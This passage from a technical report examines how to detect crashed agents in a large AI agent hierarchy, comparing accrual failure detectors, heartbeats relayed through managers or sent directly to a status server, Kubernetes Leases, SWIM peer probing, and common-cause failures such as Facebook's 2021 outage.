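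In *Quality of Service of Failure Detectors in the Presence of Loss Bursts*, Sotoma and Madeira (2003) replace the single loss rate with a Markov chain in which the chance of losing a heartbeat depends on how many the network has just lost in a row. They estimate these chances by counting bursts of each length. In their simulations, their model works better than Chen and colleagues' model when losses come in bursts and about equally well when they do not. Bursts affect the detector's accuracy but not the limit of η + δ on detection time, which does not depend on losses.

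The chain describes one link. If many agents share a link to the status server, one burst can interrupt all their heartbeats at once. The server may then suspect hundreds of healthy agents within the same ten seconds and none for the rest of the day, so a daily average is a poor guide to the load on whoever has to respond.

### Suspicion as a number

A timeout imposes the same compromise between speed and accuracy on every program that uses the detector. A scheduler may need to stop sending work to an agent after a few seconds of silence, while a controller may need much stronger evidence of failure before it discards an hour of the agent's work. Hayashibara and colleagues therefore proposed the accrual failure detector, which outputs a level of suspicion that rises as the silence lengthens, so that each program can apply its own threshold.

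Their version, the φ detector, starts from the question of how unusual the current silence would be if the agent were alive. Let P_later(t) be the probability that a live agent's next heartbeat arrives more than t seconds after the previous one. This probability shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the detector takes its logarithm and reverses the sign:

φ = −log₁₀ P_later(time now − time of last heartbeat)

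Each additional unit of φ means that the silence is ten times rarer. To estimate P_later, the monitor keeps a window of recent arrival times, computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the gaps between them, and assumes that the gaps follow a normal distribution. A threshold of φ then corresponds to a silence of μ + zσ, where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability 10^−φ. With heartbeats every 10 seconds on average, this gives:

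| φ | Share of gaps that last longer | z | Silence if σ = 2 s | Silence if σ = 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.28 | 12.6 s | 10.6 s |
| 2 | 1% | 2.33 | 14.7 s | 11.2 s |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 16.2 s | 11.5 s |

With the same threshold, the detector reacts almost five seconds sooner on a regular network than on an irregular one, without manual adjustment. Apache Pekko, an open-source toolkit for distributed applications, uses the same formula in production software. It exchanges heartbeats every second by default, according to its *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*.

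A φ of 3 means that one gap in a thousand lasts that long when the agent is alive, not that there is a 99.9% chance the agent has crashed. The 584 agents produce about five million gaps a day, so a threshold of 3 gives about 5,000 false suspicions a day even if the normal distribution fits perfectly. If ten agents crash that day, only about one suspicion in 500 is correct.

The normal distribution also does not account for lost heartbeats. After one loss the gap is about 20 seconds, which is five standard deviations above the mean when σ is 2 seconds, so φ reaches 6.5. Under the model, such a gap should occur about once in 3.5 million, but with a loss rate of 1% it occurs once in a hundred. Thresholds of 2 or 3 would therefore turn nearly every lost heartbeat into a false suspicion, about 50,000 a day. In the test between Switzerland and Japan, the rate of mistakes dropped noticeably between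 thresholds of 8 and 12, where single losses stopped causing suspicions. The 25-second timeout corresponds to a φ of about 13.5 in the example, so a φ detector with a threshold of 3 is far more aggressive than that timeout.

On the recorded data, the φ detector and Chen and colleagues' adaptive detector performed about equally well. The φ detector was slightly better when tuned for speed, and Chen and colleagues' was slightly better when tuned for accuracy. Hayashibara and colleagues warn against giving this difference much weight and claim only that the φ detector's flexibility does not reduce performance.

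*Definition and Specification of Accrual Failure Detectors* (Défago, Urbán and colleagues, 2005) gives a general definition that does not depend on φ. If a process has failed, its suspicion level must eventually stop falling and keep rising by at least a fixed amount within some finite number of queries. If the process has not failed, its level must stay below some limit, which nobody knows in advance. The paper focuses on a class of accrual detectors equivalent in power to the eventually perfect detector, so the scale adds flexibility but does not remove the uncertainty about whether a silent process has failed.

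Défago and colleagues give two uses for the scale. A manager with a new task can rank its workers by suspicion level and pick the one most likely to be running. A manager can also raise the threshold for restarting a task the longer it has run, because a mistaken restart would discard more work. It could restart a two-minute-old task at a low threshold and require much more evidence before restarting one that has run for three hours, whereas a fixed timeout would treat both the same.

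### Long model and tool calls

The methods so far assume that a healthy process sends heartbeats at regular intervals. A server can usually do this, but in many agents each model or tool call blocks the loop, so the agent cannot send a heartbeat until the call returns. The gaps between heartbeats then depend on how long the agent's steps take.

Those times vary enormously. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, recorded about 357,000 steps and 432,000 tool calls by the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which 43 developers used in their daily work over roughly eight months. Each step consists of one call to the model and the tool calls that result from it:

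| Time per step | Median | One in ten takes longer than | One in a hundred takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model generation | 4.9 s | 20.2 s | 1.3 min |
| Tool execution | 0.1 s | 10.0 s | 3.2 min |

Tool calls took from milliseconds to hours. Only 4% lasted more than a minute, but they accounted for 85% of the time spent in tools.

The 25-second timeout would be unusable if the 512 migration workers behaved like these agents and sent heartbeats only between calls. An average step took 28.3 seconds, so a worker running around the clock would complete about 3,050 steps a day. The model call alone would outlast the timeout in at least 1% of steps. Across all 512 workers, this would cause more than 15,000 false suspicions a day, about 30 times as many as independent message losses cause, even without counting long tool calls.

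A φ detector would not solve this problem, because the tool times are far from normally distributed. Their average is more than a hundred times their median. The monitor could use the observed distribution instead, but it would need many samples. Hayashibara and colleagues used a window of 1,000 heartbeats. An agent that sends one every 10 seconds takes almost three hours to fill that window, and many subagents finish long before then.

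Data from other agents are of limited help in predicting how long a tool call will take. In *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026), a study of how long agents wait for tool calls, the same command ran about ten times faster in one environment than in another, so predictions that pooled past calls from different environments were poor near the end of a call. One existing scheduler requires about a hundred past calls of a tool before it relies on their distribution, and only a handful of tools in the data had that many. Zhu and colleagues also found wide variation within a single tool. Claude Code's command-line tool took anywhere from milliseconds to minutes, because a command may list a directory or run a full test suite. They recommend basing predictions on the tool's name, what the agent asked it to do, and recent durations.

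A more reliable solution is to separate the heartbeat from the step. *AGNT2* (2026), a design for a blockchain layer on which agents call each other's services, normally declares a peer unreachable after three seconds of silence. Because this would flag a model in the middle of an answer as crashed, the design puts the heartbeat in a sidecar, a small helper program that runs next to the agent and replies within milliseconds whether or not the model has finished. The answer has a separate time limit, based on the time within which the agent declares it will finish 99% of its calls. The paper estimates this time at 5 to 20 seconds for medium-sized requests and longer for agents that use tools. The coding agents' 1.3 minutes suggests that agents with tools can take several times as long.

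However, the sidecar's heartbeat shows only that the sidecar is running. The agent next to it may have been stuck for an hour. Gosmar and colleagues instead recommend sending the heartbeat from the main work loop, because a separate thread can keep reporting after the loop has stopped.

A loop that does not block can meet this recommendation and still send heartbeats during a long call. It starts the model call, checks every few seconds whether the answer has arrived, and sends a heartbeat each time. The draft protocol lets the agent mark such a heartbeat with "model-call" or "tool-call", so an observer can see what the agent is waiting for. The gaps between heartbeats then depend mainly on the network and the machine again, and the earlier calculations apply. These heartbeats still do not show that the call will ever return. Showing that requires a separate measure of progress.

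Many existing agents would need changes to work this way, and some tools freeze the whole process while they run. For those agents the operator has to choose a timeout that allows for long silences.

### One timeout or several

A single timeout for all 584 agents has to be long enough for the slowest. To avoid suspecting the worker with the nine-minute test run, the server would have to wait at least nine minutes for every agent. It would then notice the crashed lead at about 14:29 instead of 14:20:25. This is a bad tradeoff, because a late alarm about a lead delays 64 services, compared with one for a worker.

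Under the draft protocol, each agent declares its own heartbeat interval, so the timeouts can differ. The leads mostly wait for results and could easily send a heartbeat every 10 seconds, while workers whose tools block the loop could declare a longer interval. If an agent declares the maximum of 300 seconds, the server waits 12.5 minutes before marking it unreachable. The draft requires at least one heartbeat in every declared interval, so a worker that blocks for nine minutes would violate it even at the maximum, although the server would not mark the worker unreachable.

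An interval declared at registration is crude because it also applies to the worker's short steps. If the worker crashes while reading a file, the server takes 12.5 minutes to notice, as it would during a test run. Timeouts that depend on the current operation are more precise. The training system in *T1* (2026), which trains agents to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, uses such timeouts. A single training step takes about an hour, and *T1* reports that time limits designed for one machine misclassified slow participants as failed. First steps were naturally slow, for example because the program was still compiling code for the graphics processors.

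They therefore allow each participant 600 seconds before the regular checks begin. After that they check every 30 seconds and allow 120 seconds for a response. When the system rebuilds a group of processors that have to communicate, the limit is between 30 and 120 minutes. Every command that controls the system has a deadline, but bulk data transfers have none, since a healthy copy may take several minutes. In most of the failures they observed, a participant waited forever, and a missing deadline on a single command could stall the whole job. These participants are parts of a training job rather than agents in a hierarchy, but they also mix very short and very long steps.

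For the migration, a worker could announce each long operation before it starts. At 14:30:00 it would tell the status server that it is about to run tests and may be silent for up to 12 minutes. The server would extend the timeout for this one operation and return to 25 seconds at the next heartbeat. The draft protocol has no message that changes the heartbeat timeout in this way. An agent can declare a maximum duration for a task, but that serves a different purpose.

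Such an announcement works best if the 12 minutes are an enforced limit rather than a prediction, because the evidence on tool calls suggests that predictions will often be wrong. If the program that runs the tests stops them after 12 minutes, the worker can send a heartbeat shortly afterwards, unless its machine has stalled too. AGNT2's sidecar similarly cancels an unfinished call 200 milliseconds before the deadline and reports a timeout. Enforcement supplies the maximum length that an adaptive timeout needs to stop making mistakes. The drawback is that the worker occasionally loses a test run that would have finished in the thirteenth minute.

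## Heartbeats that pass through managers and heartbeats that bypass them

The timeouts described so far are for agents that send their heartbeats straight to a status server. In a plain hierarchy, an agent knows only its manager, so its heartbeats go through that manager, as its results do. This design needs no extra connections or services, and it works as long as every manager on the route keeps running.

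### The cost of relaying

Suppose each worker in the migration sends a heartbeat to its sub-lead every 10 seconds, each sub-lead sends one to its lead, and each lead sends one to the controller. A manager's heartbeat includes the latest state of every agent below it. If a worker crashes, the news travels in three steps:

1. The sub-lead suspects the worker 25 seconds after its last heartbeat.
2. The sub-lead includes the suspicion in its next heartbeat to the lead, up to 10 seconds later.
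3. The lead includes it in its next heartbeat to the controller, up to another 10 seconds later.

The controller therefore learns of the crash 25 to 45 seconds after the worker's last heartbeat, with an average of 35 seconds. Managers could avoid most of the extra delay by forwarding each new suspicion at once, but a lead whose loop blocks during a model call cannot do so until the call returns. Among the coding agents that Zhu and colleagues recorded, one model call in a hundred took longer than 1.3 minutes.

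Relaying heartbeats spreads the work of receiving them, so each manager and the controller receive eight every 10 seconds. The total stays the same, because each of the 584 agents still sends one per interval.

A more serious weakness is the dependence on managers. The hierarchy has 72 of them, 8 leads and 64 sub-leads. If each is up 99% of the time (about 14 minutes of downtime a day) and they fail independently, all 72 are up together only 0.99⁷² ≈ 48% of the time. The rest of the time, the controller receives no reports from some agents. Most of these gaps are small. A worker's reports pass through only its own sub-lead and lead, which are both up 98% of the time, so on average about 10 of the 512 workers are out of view. But a crashed sub-lead hides 8 agents at once, and a crashed lead hides 72.

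An operator can make relays more reliable by having the program around the model copy the workers' states into each heartbeat, so that the states are included even if the model leaves them out of its summary. This does not help when the manager crashes, because the program normally stops as well.

### The argument for a bypass

The case for sending heartbeats past the managers rests on three premises:

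1. If an agent's reports reach the controller only through its manager, they stop when the manager fails.
2. The controller then cannot tell a branch that has nothing to report from one that has crashed.
3. A signal that does not pass through the manager continues after the manager fails.

It follows that a controller responsible for every agent needs at least one signal from each agent that avoids the managers above it.

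Giving each sub-lead a second address to use when its lead stops answering still creates a bypass, and the sub-lead uses it only after noticing the failure.

What the managers relay affects how well the controller can tell a dead branch from an idle one. In the version without heartbeats, the controller had no sign that the third lead had crashed at 14:20. With relayed heartbeats, it suspects the lead at 14:20:25 but learns nothing about the 72 agents below. They may still be working, may have finished and be waiting for a lead that no longer exists, or may have crashed too. If the controller restarts the whole branch, it discards 20 minutes of work by each of 64 workers, or about 21 hours of agent time. If direct heartbeats show that the 72 agents are still running, it may need to replace only the lead.

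The claim that a direct signal survives the manager's failure is the weakest of the three, because the agent may share a machine or a network with its manager, and one fault can then silence both. Some frameworks may also run subagents inside the manager's process, so a crash there stops the subagents and their heartbeats. The bypass is still useful in this case, because the controller correctly detects that the whole branch has stopped.

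Only the heartbeats need to bypass the managers. Tasks and results can still go through the managers, which provide useful summaries.

### Direct heartbeats to the controller

In the simplest bypass, each agent receives the controller's address along with its task. Every 10 seconds it sends a heartbeat with its own identifier to that address. The controller records the arrival time in a table with one row per agent. About once a second, it marks as suspected any agent whose last heartbeat arrived more than 25 seconds ago. The depth of the hierarchy no longer affects detection time, so the controller suspects a silent worker as quickly as a silent lead.

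This design suits a controller that is an ordinary program. A person cannot run 584 timers, and an agent that spends minutes in model calls would miss deadlines, so both need a separate program to receive the heartbeats. Even an ordinary program has its monitoring tied to its other work. If the controller restarts, it loses the table unless it saved a copy, and any dashboard or alerting system has to get its data from a controller that may be busy.

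### A shared status server

The Agent Status Protocol moves the table into a service of its own. Gosmar and colleagues define three roles: agents push events, a status server aggregates them, and observers subscribe to the result. In the migration, the controller would be an observer, and the process would run as follows:

1. The operator gives each agent the server's address and a credential when deploying it.
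2. The agent registers and declares its heartbeat interval.
3. It then sends heartbeats, plus an event whenever its state changes. Each event is a small structured text message over HTTP, the ordinary protocol of the web.
4. The server checks the credential, updates the agent's state and restarts its timer.
5. The controller fetches a snapshot of all the agents and then opens a stream, over which the server sends every later change. If the connection breaks, the controller gives the number of the last update it received, and the server sends the ones it missed.

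Agents start every connection, apart from an optional probe by the server, and they do not need to know who is observing them.

The server records five independent parts of an agent's state: lifecycle (such as idle or busy), health, task, floor (whose turn it is in a shared conversation) and governance (restrictions that an operator or a safety filter has imposed). An agent can therefore be busy, rate-limited and working on a task at the same time. When an agent becomes unreachable, the server should keep showing its last known task but mark it as stale. This fixes the problem in the earlier example, where the third lead's task could still read "working" hours after the lead had crashed.

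Managers can still speed up detection. A sub-lead that started a worker's process may see it exit long before the 25-second timeout. The protocol lets the sub-lead report the worker as "crashed", which overrides the worker's own last report until the worker sends a new event. If the sub-lead is also down, the controller relies on the timeout.

An operator can run the protocol without a dedicated server by building the server's functions into an existing component, relying on a message broker, or letting events travel inside the agents' conversations. Gosmar and colleagues warn that liveness detection becomes weaker as these functions spread out, because no single component then has an authoritative view. Hierarchies add another problem, because heartbeats pass through a manager again if the operator builds the server into one of the leads.

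Short-lived agents raise a similar problem because an agent that exists for a single invocation has no process to send heartbeats between invocations. The draft recommends that a lasting component, such as the orchestrator or the hosting platform, report on its behalf. If the orchestrator is the agent's manager, the reports again depend on the manager, so the hosting platform is the better choice. The draft also defines no registration field for an agent's manager, so an operator who wants the server to store the hierarchy has to add it as an extension.

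### Leases in a central store

Kubernetes, the most widely used container orchestrator, has its machines write to a shared database instead of sending heartbeats to a monitor. It calls each machine a node, and a program called the kubelet runs on every node. Kubernetes' *Node Status* describes how the kubelet reports:

1. The kubelet creates a small record called a Lease for its node.
2. Every 10 seconds it updates the Lease. If an update fails, it tries again after 200 milliseconds and then at growing intervals of up to 7 seconds.
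3. If the programs that manage the cluster have not heard from the node for 50 seconds, the default grace period (one passage of the documentation says 40), they change its readiness to "Unknown". The scheduler then stops placing most new work there.

Each update to a node's Lease overwrites one field, the time of the last renewal, and Kubernetes uses that time to determine whether the node is available. A node's Lease serves only as a heartbeat, although a lease normally means permission to act that expires unless renewed. Kubernetes also uses Leases in that normal sense, to ensure that only one copy of a component is in charge.

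If the network drops one update, the kubelet retries and usually succeeds a fraction of a second later, so isolated losses hardly affect the gaps between renewals. Because the renewal times are stored, a monitor can restart and read the latest ones without waiting for new ones, and several monitors can read the same records. A monitor that compares those times with its own clock needs the clocks to agree roughly, but it doesn't need this agreement if it instead times how long the stored value has stayed the same.

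Node Leases alone would not be enough for the migration, because they track only machines. If a worker crashes and its machine stays up, the kubelet keeps renewing the Lease. Each of the 584 agents would need to renew its own record.

### Peer probing with SWIM

The designs so far have one central receiver. SWIM, a protocol published by Das, Gupta and Motivala (2002), in *SWIM*, has none. All the members of a group check each other, and news of a failure spreads through the group like an infection. Time is divided into periods, and in each period every member does the following:

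1. It picks another member and sends it a ping.
2. If a reply arrives within a short time-out, based on the usual round trip, the check is over.
3. If not, it asks *k* other members, chosen at random, to ping the silent member and pass back any reply.
4. If it has received no reply by any route when the period ends, it suspects the silent member.

The indirect pings in step 3 deal with congestion or a fault on the path between two members. In the migration, a worker that could not reach the third lead would ask, say, three other agents to try before suspecting that the lead had failed.

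These extra routes greatly reduce false suspicions. Suppose the network loses 1% of messages independently. A direct check needs two messages to arrive, so it fails with probability 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%. An indirect check needs four, so it fails with probability 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 4%. With a 10-second period, 584 agents make about five million checks a day. One indirect route leaves about 4,000 false suspicions a day, two leave about 160, and three leave about six. Six a day is close to the figure for the 35-second timeout, and both figures hold only if losses do not come in bursts.

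SWIM detects a crash quickly because anyone may find it. In a group of *n* members, each picks the crashed one with a chance of about 1/*n* per period. The chance that nobody picks it is

(1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1) ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

so in every period there is a 63% chance that somebody does. The expected time to first detection is then 1/0.63 ≈ 1.58 periods, or about 16 seconds if a period lasts 10, and this hardly depends on the size of the group. Larger groups have more members to check but also more members checking.

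The load on each member stays constant for the same reason. In each period, a member sends one ping and answers one on average, so it sends two messages and receives two. Das and colleagues measured averages of about two in groups of up to 55 computers and found no clear trend in the time to first detection as groups grew. These tests did not cover groups of hundreds or thousands, so the claim for those sizes depends on the mathematics.

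The original protocol picked each target at random, so in theory a crash could go undetected by every member for any length of time. Das and colleagues fixed this by having each member go through its list in shuffled order, which limits the gap between two checks of the same target to 2*m* − 1 periods for a list of *m* members. With 583 members on the list and 10-second periods, that is over three hours. But this limit applies to one member checking alone. When all members are checking, fewer than one crash in a hundred remains undetected after five periods.

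Members attach news of failures to the pings and replies they already send, so spreading it takes no extra messages. The time to reach nearly everyone grows only with the logarithm of the group size. A suspected member stays in the group for a while. If it hears of the suspicion, it can announce that it is alive, using a version number that only it may increase, so the announcement overrides the older suspicion. If no such announcement arrives in time, the others declare it failed.

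Das and colleagues tested this delay by dropping 10% of all packets while 17 processes joined a group one by one. They used a single indirect route, which leaves about 6% of checks wrong at that loss rate. The group settled at 12 members with the suspicion stage. Without it, the group settled at 4 members when news spread by infection and at 2 when members broadcast it. The suspicion stage also slows confirmation, because the waiting time in these experiments was several times longer than first detection. Uber had used the protocol in production for several years by 2016, according to a later abstract of Gupta and Motivala's *SWIM* (2002).

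A controller can join a SWIM group as an ordinary member and read its own membership list. Managers have no special role in the group, so when a lead crashes, the group loses one of its 584 probers and the controller can still see the other agents. But the protocol suits AI agents less well than servers. Every agent has to accept connections from every other, which firewalls and sandboxes often prevent. An agent that blocks during a long tool call also cannot answer pings, whether they come directly or through other members. A sidecar could answer for it, but with the weakness already described.

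With 10-second intervals and periods, the five routes compare as follows for the migration:

| Route | Messages per 10 s | Most that one component receives | Controller learns of a worker's crash | What the signal depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay through managers | 584 | 8 | 25–45 s after the last heartbeat | The worker's sub-lead and lead |
| Direct to the controller | 584 | 584 | 25 s after the last heartbeat | The controller |
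| Status server | 584 | 584 | 25 s after the last heartbeat | The server |
| Leases | 584 | 584 | 25 s after the last renewal, plus the time until the next check | The database and a monitor |
| SWIM | About 1,170 | About 2 on average | About 16 s after the crash on average, plus the time to spread | Any members that are up |

Only the count for SWIM includes replies. A status server or a database also acknowledges each message, so the true difference in traffic is small.

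### Hierarchies of monitors

Grid computing, which pools computers from many institutions for large calculations, faced the problem of scale before AI agents did, and its designers often arranged failure detectors in a hierarchy. *Performance Analysis of a Hierarchical Failure Detector* (Bertier, Marin and Sens, 2003) describes a detector service that several applications share. An extra layer adapts the detector's speed and accuracy to each application's needs, and the hierarchy reduces the number of messages and the processor load.

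A hierarchy saves many heartbeats when every process has to monitor every other. Among 584 agents, full monitoring would take 584 × 583 ≈ 340,000 heartbeats per round. Eight groups of 73 would need about 42,000 if agents monitored only their own group and one member of each group handled the exchange between groups. A single controller that monitors all 584 agents directly needs only 584, so this argument for a hierarchy does not apply when there is just one observer.

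*Robust Failure Detection Architecture for Large Scale Distributed Systems* (Dobre, Pop and colleagues, 2009) combines groups with gossip. Several detectors in each cluster monitor its processes and regularly exchange their levels of suspicion. If one detector loses its connection to a healthy process, it can learn from another that the process still answers. Designated detectors at the border pass information between clusters only when an application asks for it. Dobre and colleagues assume that an application's tasks mostly run in one cluster or a few neighbouring ones, so such requests are rare. This keeps traffic between clusters low, but a controller that constantly monitors agents in every cluster would lose much of that benefit.

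In these designs the hierarchy consists of dedicated monitors, and it should differ from the hierarchy of managers if heartbeats are to bypass them. An operator with agents in eight data centres could run a small monitor in each that reports to the controller, so that a crashed lead would not interrupt its workers' reports. A crashed monitor would still hide every agent in its data centre from the controller, just as a crashed lead hides its workers when it relays their heartbeats. Das and colleagues make a similar criticism of hierarchical systems: operators have to configure and maintain the structure carefully, and the detector's accuracy depends on how robust that structure is.

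Some designs use one structure to detect failures and another to announce them. *Failure Detection and Propagation in HPC systems* (Bosilca, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2016) describes such a design for supercomputers. SWIM makes a similar separation, since it sends updates only when something has changed, whereas traditional heartbeats go to everyone even when nothing has.

### A simulated comparison

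Sriram and Cliff (2010), in *Effects of component-subscription network topology on large-scale data centre performance scaling*, simulated data centres with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 nodes. Each node needed to know which of a limited set of other nodes were working, and the set grew with the square root of the total, from 10 to 100. Between 0.01% and 10% of the nodes failed each minute. Sriram and Cliff compared four ways to distribute this information:

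- central monitors that collect every node's state and inform whoever needs it
- a hierarchy that passes states up and down
- simple peer-to-peer checks, in which each node contacts the others directly
- transitive peer-to-peer checks, in which a contacted node also passes on what it has heard about others

A node counted as inconsistent if it was wrong about any of the nodes in its set. At small sizes and low failure rates, the methods hardly differed. At 1,000 nodes with 10% failing each minute, both peer-to-peer methods had visibly fewer inconsistent nodes than the central and hierarchical ones. The load grew fastest under the central method. Under every method, the share of inconsistent nodes rose with the size of the data centre.

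The transitive method did well only when nodes chose their sets at random. When neighbouring nodes followed mostly the same others, the method saved many messages, but more than half of 10,000 nodes were inconsistent at failure rates of 1% and 10% a minute. Nodes kept passing old information around in circles before detecting that it was wrong. How nodes chose their sets made no significant difference to the hierarchical method.

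The result for central monitoring applies only partly to a controller. In the simulation, 10,000 nodes each followed 100 others, so the central monitors had to serve a million subscriptions. In an agent hierarchy, the only readers are the controller and perhaps a few dashboards. Sriram and Cliff also measured whether peers had up-to-date views of each other, not how soon one observer notices a crash. Their finding about stale information is more relevant, because any relay can pass on a state that has since changed. A relayed report should therefore include the time of the agent's own last heartbeat, so the controller can see how old the information is.

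### Load

A common objection to a bypass is that thousands of agents would overwhelm whatever receives their heartbeats. The load is the number of agents divided by the heartbeat interval:

584 agents / 10 s = 58.4 messages per second

100,000 agents / 10 s = 10,000 messages per second

The larger hierarchy has more than three times as many agents as the 30,000 that Anthropic reported running at once in August 2026. If a heartbeat takes one kilobyte, including headers, 10,000 a second amount to 10 megabytes a second, which is well within the capacity of an ordinary server's network connection. The server does little more for each message than check a credential and record the time. Lengthening the interval to 30 seconds cuts the load to about 3,300 messages a second, but it raises the timeout to 75 seconds if the timeout is 2.5 intervals.

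Heartbeats can also arrive in bursts that an average rate doesn't show. If a controller starts thousands of agents in the same second, their heartbeats will arrive together every 10 seconds unless each agent adds a small random delay. All the agents may also try to reconnect at once after a server outage. The kubelet reduces this problem by waiting longer between successive retries, and the Agent Status Protocol lets an overloaded server specify how long an agent should wait before trying again. The draft doesn't define a non-HTTP version for high event rates. Gosmar and colleagues suggest message brokers and similar transports for deployments with thousands of agents, but leave the details for later.

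### A new bottleneck

Central receivers have failed at rates far below 10,000 messages a second. *Efficient Node Heartbeats* (2018) explains why Kubernetes developers introduced the Lease. Until then, the kubelet reported by updating the node's whole status record every 10 seconds. The record included details such as the software images on the node and could easily exceed 15 kilobytes, and the database stored a full copy for every update. In tests with more than 2,000 nodes, or about 200 heartbeats a second, the database reached its size limit and refused all writes, including those unrelated to heartbeats.

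The developers kept the central database and made the heartbeats smaller. The kubelet now renews its small Lease every 10 seconds and sends the full record only when something changes or, by default, after five minutes. In clusters of 5,000 nodes the change at least halved the size of the database, and some requests to the cluster became up to 20–30% faster.

A status server for agents could have the same problem. Gosmar and colleagues recommend keeping an append-only event history for later investigation, for as long as the operator chooses. If this history includes every heartbeat, at about 350 bytes each, 100,000 agents add some 300 gigabytes a day, nearly all of it recording no change. Keeping only each agent's latest heartbeat and a history of state changes avoids this. Storing heartbeats in a separate database would also prevent a flood of them from blocking the controller's other work.

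An overloaded receiver must not silently discard heartbeats either, because the monitor would then suspect healthy agents. The Kubernetes developers considered sending heartbeats through the cluster's general event system but rejected the idea, partly because that system may silently drop events under strain, and missing heartbeats could lead Kubernetes to move work off healthy nodes.

If one server is still too small, several can split the agents between them. Each heartbeat concerns only one agent, so the servers don't have to coordinate, and the controller can subscribe to all of them. The draft protocol allows several servers but does not define how to combine their data, so the operator would have to write that part. A group too large for several servers could use SWIM. One server has ample capacity for 584 agents, and the greater concern is that if it failed, the controller would lose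 the heartbeats of all of them at once.

### Interference with managers

With direct heartbeats, the controller also learns of failures that its managers may already be handling. Suppose a worker crashes at 14:30:00 and both its sub-lead and the controller suspect it at 14:30:25. If each starts a replacement, two agents migrate the same service. A controller that intervenes in every branch also loses much of the benefit of having managers, because it has to handle hundreds of routine failures itself.

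The operator can meet this objection by limiting when the controller acts, while still letting it monitor every agent. Recovery is left to the lowest manager above the failure that is still running. In the example, the sub-lead's heartbeats continue, so the controller lets the sub-lead recover the worker and intervenes only if the worker is still missing after, say, two minutes. If the sub-lead is silent too, the lead above it takes over. The controller acts at once only if the lead has also gone silent. It needs the direct heartbeats to apply this rule, because without them it would not know which managers were still running.

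Kubernetes similarly separates detecting a failure from responding to it. Under the 2018 defaults, it stopped sending new work to a node that had been silent for 40 seconds but waited five minutes before it began to remove the work already there. Managers can also read from the status server. A sub-lead that subscribes to its eight workers' status updates sees the same record as the controller, so the two are less likely to disagree about which workers are missing. Both still have to know which of them is responsible for replacing a missing worker.

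## Whether the second path is independent, and what happens when the monitor fails

Direct heartbeats help only if they keep arriving when the managers' reports stop. If the status server runs on the same machine as the third lead, a power failure on that machine stops the lead's reports and every agent's heartbeats at the same time. The controller then has no more information about the lead's branch than it would with a single path.

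### What two paths can share

An independent path is a route for signals that does not fail for the same reasons as the reporting hierarchy. Complete independence is impossible because both paths start at the same agent and end at the same controller. Sharing the agent does no harm, since its heartbeats should stop when it stops. But a single fault in anything else the paths share can cut both while the agent is still running. Independence is a matter of degree and depends on the fault. For example, a status server on the lead's machine keeps running when the lead's program crashes, but a power failure stops both.

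| Shared by both paths | A fault that stops both |
|---|---|
| Host | The machine that runs a lead and the status server loses power |
| Network | A routing error cuts off the data centre that contains the leads and the server |
| Credentials | The agents' access tokens expire, so managers and the server reject every message |
| Clock | A wrong clock makes valid certificates look expired, so secure connections fail |
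| Software version | An update breaks the library that sends both reports and heartbeats |
| Model provider | The provider goes down, and the agents need a model call to send anything |
| Operator | One engineer applies a wrong setting to the managers and the server at once |

An expired credential can make many agents appear to have crashed at once. Under the Agent Status Protocol, the server rejects events with invalid credentials, so after 2.5 intervals it marks the agents unreachable even though they are still sending heartbeats. A direct probe can distinguish this from a real crash. In the draft by Gosmar and colleagues, the server adds the reason "no-heartbeat-probe-ok" when it is receiving no valid heartbeats from an agent but the agent answers a probe.

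An outage at a shared model provider stops only the signals that need a model. If ordinary code sends the heartbeats, they continue, and the code can report that a dependency is down. But if the controller is an agent that uses the same provider, it cannot act on the alarm.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers call a single fault that disables several components a common-cause failure. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes such failures in digital control systems as a shared cause combined with a coupling mechanism. In the expired-token example, the cause is the expiry, and the coupling is that both paths use the same tokens. An operator may not be able to prevent every expiry, but can remove the coupling by giving the heartbeats their own token with a different expiry date.

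The simplest way to put numbers on this is the beta-factor model. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, it attributes a share β of a component's failures to common causes and the remaining 1 − β to random failures of that component alone. If each path is down for a share q of the time, both are down together for about

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to overlap. If each path is down 1% of the time, this gives:

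| β | Both down | Per year | Chance that the second path is down when the first is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 53 minutes | 1% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 1.7 hours | 2% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 9.5 hours | 11% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 44 hours | 50% |

The last column matters most, because the controller needs the second path when the first has failed. If a tenth of the failures are shared, the second path is unavailable in one of every nine such cases instead of one in a hundred.

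With β at 10%, making each path more reliable hardly helps. Halving the random failures of both paths only reduces the time when both are down from 0.108% to 0.102%. Adding a third path with the same shared causes instead reduces the time when all paths are down to 0.100%. Lowering β to 1% with the original two paths reduces it to 0.02%. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, likewise warn that such failures can cancel the benefit of redundancy. They credit the nuclear industry with leading work on the problem since the 1970s.

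The model is crude. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models* notes that it allows only for failures of single components and of the whole group. It therefore underrates a third path that avoids some of the shared causes. The calculation also assumes that shared failures last no longer than others, although a fault that disables repair tools can last much longer. β is also uncertain. Under the safety standard IEC 61508, experts estimate it for hardware by scoring a checklist about design, implementation and operating practices. The 10% used here is illustrative, and the operator of an agent hierarchy would have to look for shared causes in records of past incidents.

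### Facebook's outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's main network and its separate "out-of-band" network for reaching equipment were down at the same time, according to an account the company published the next day (Facebook, 2021). A private network, the backbone, connects the company's data centres to each other and to smaller facilities that link them to the internet. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity cut all its connections instead. An audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug let it through.

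The smaller facilities run the name servers, which translate web names into numerical addresses. Each facility announces to the rest of the internet how to reach its name servers, but withdraws the announcement if they cannot contact the data centres. This health check makes sense when one facility loses its connection, because users can go to another. On 4 October all the facilities lost their connections at once, so they all withdrew their announcements. The name servers were still running, but nobody could reach them.

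Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network, and many of their tools for investigating outages had stopped working because they relied on the name servers. The out-of-band network was down too. Facebook does not explain why, so it is unclear whether that network depended on the backbone, the name servers or something else. Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres, where strict physical security delayed them. The hardware was also designed to be difficult to modify, even on site.

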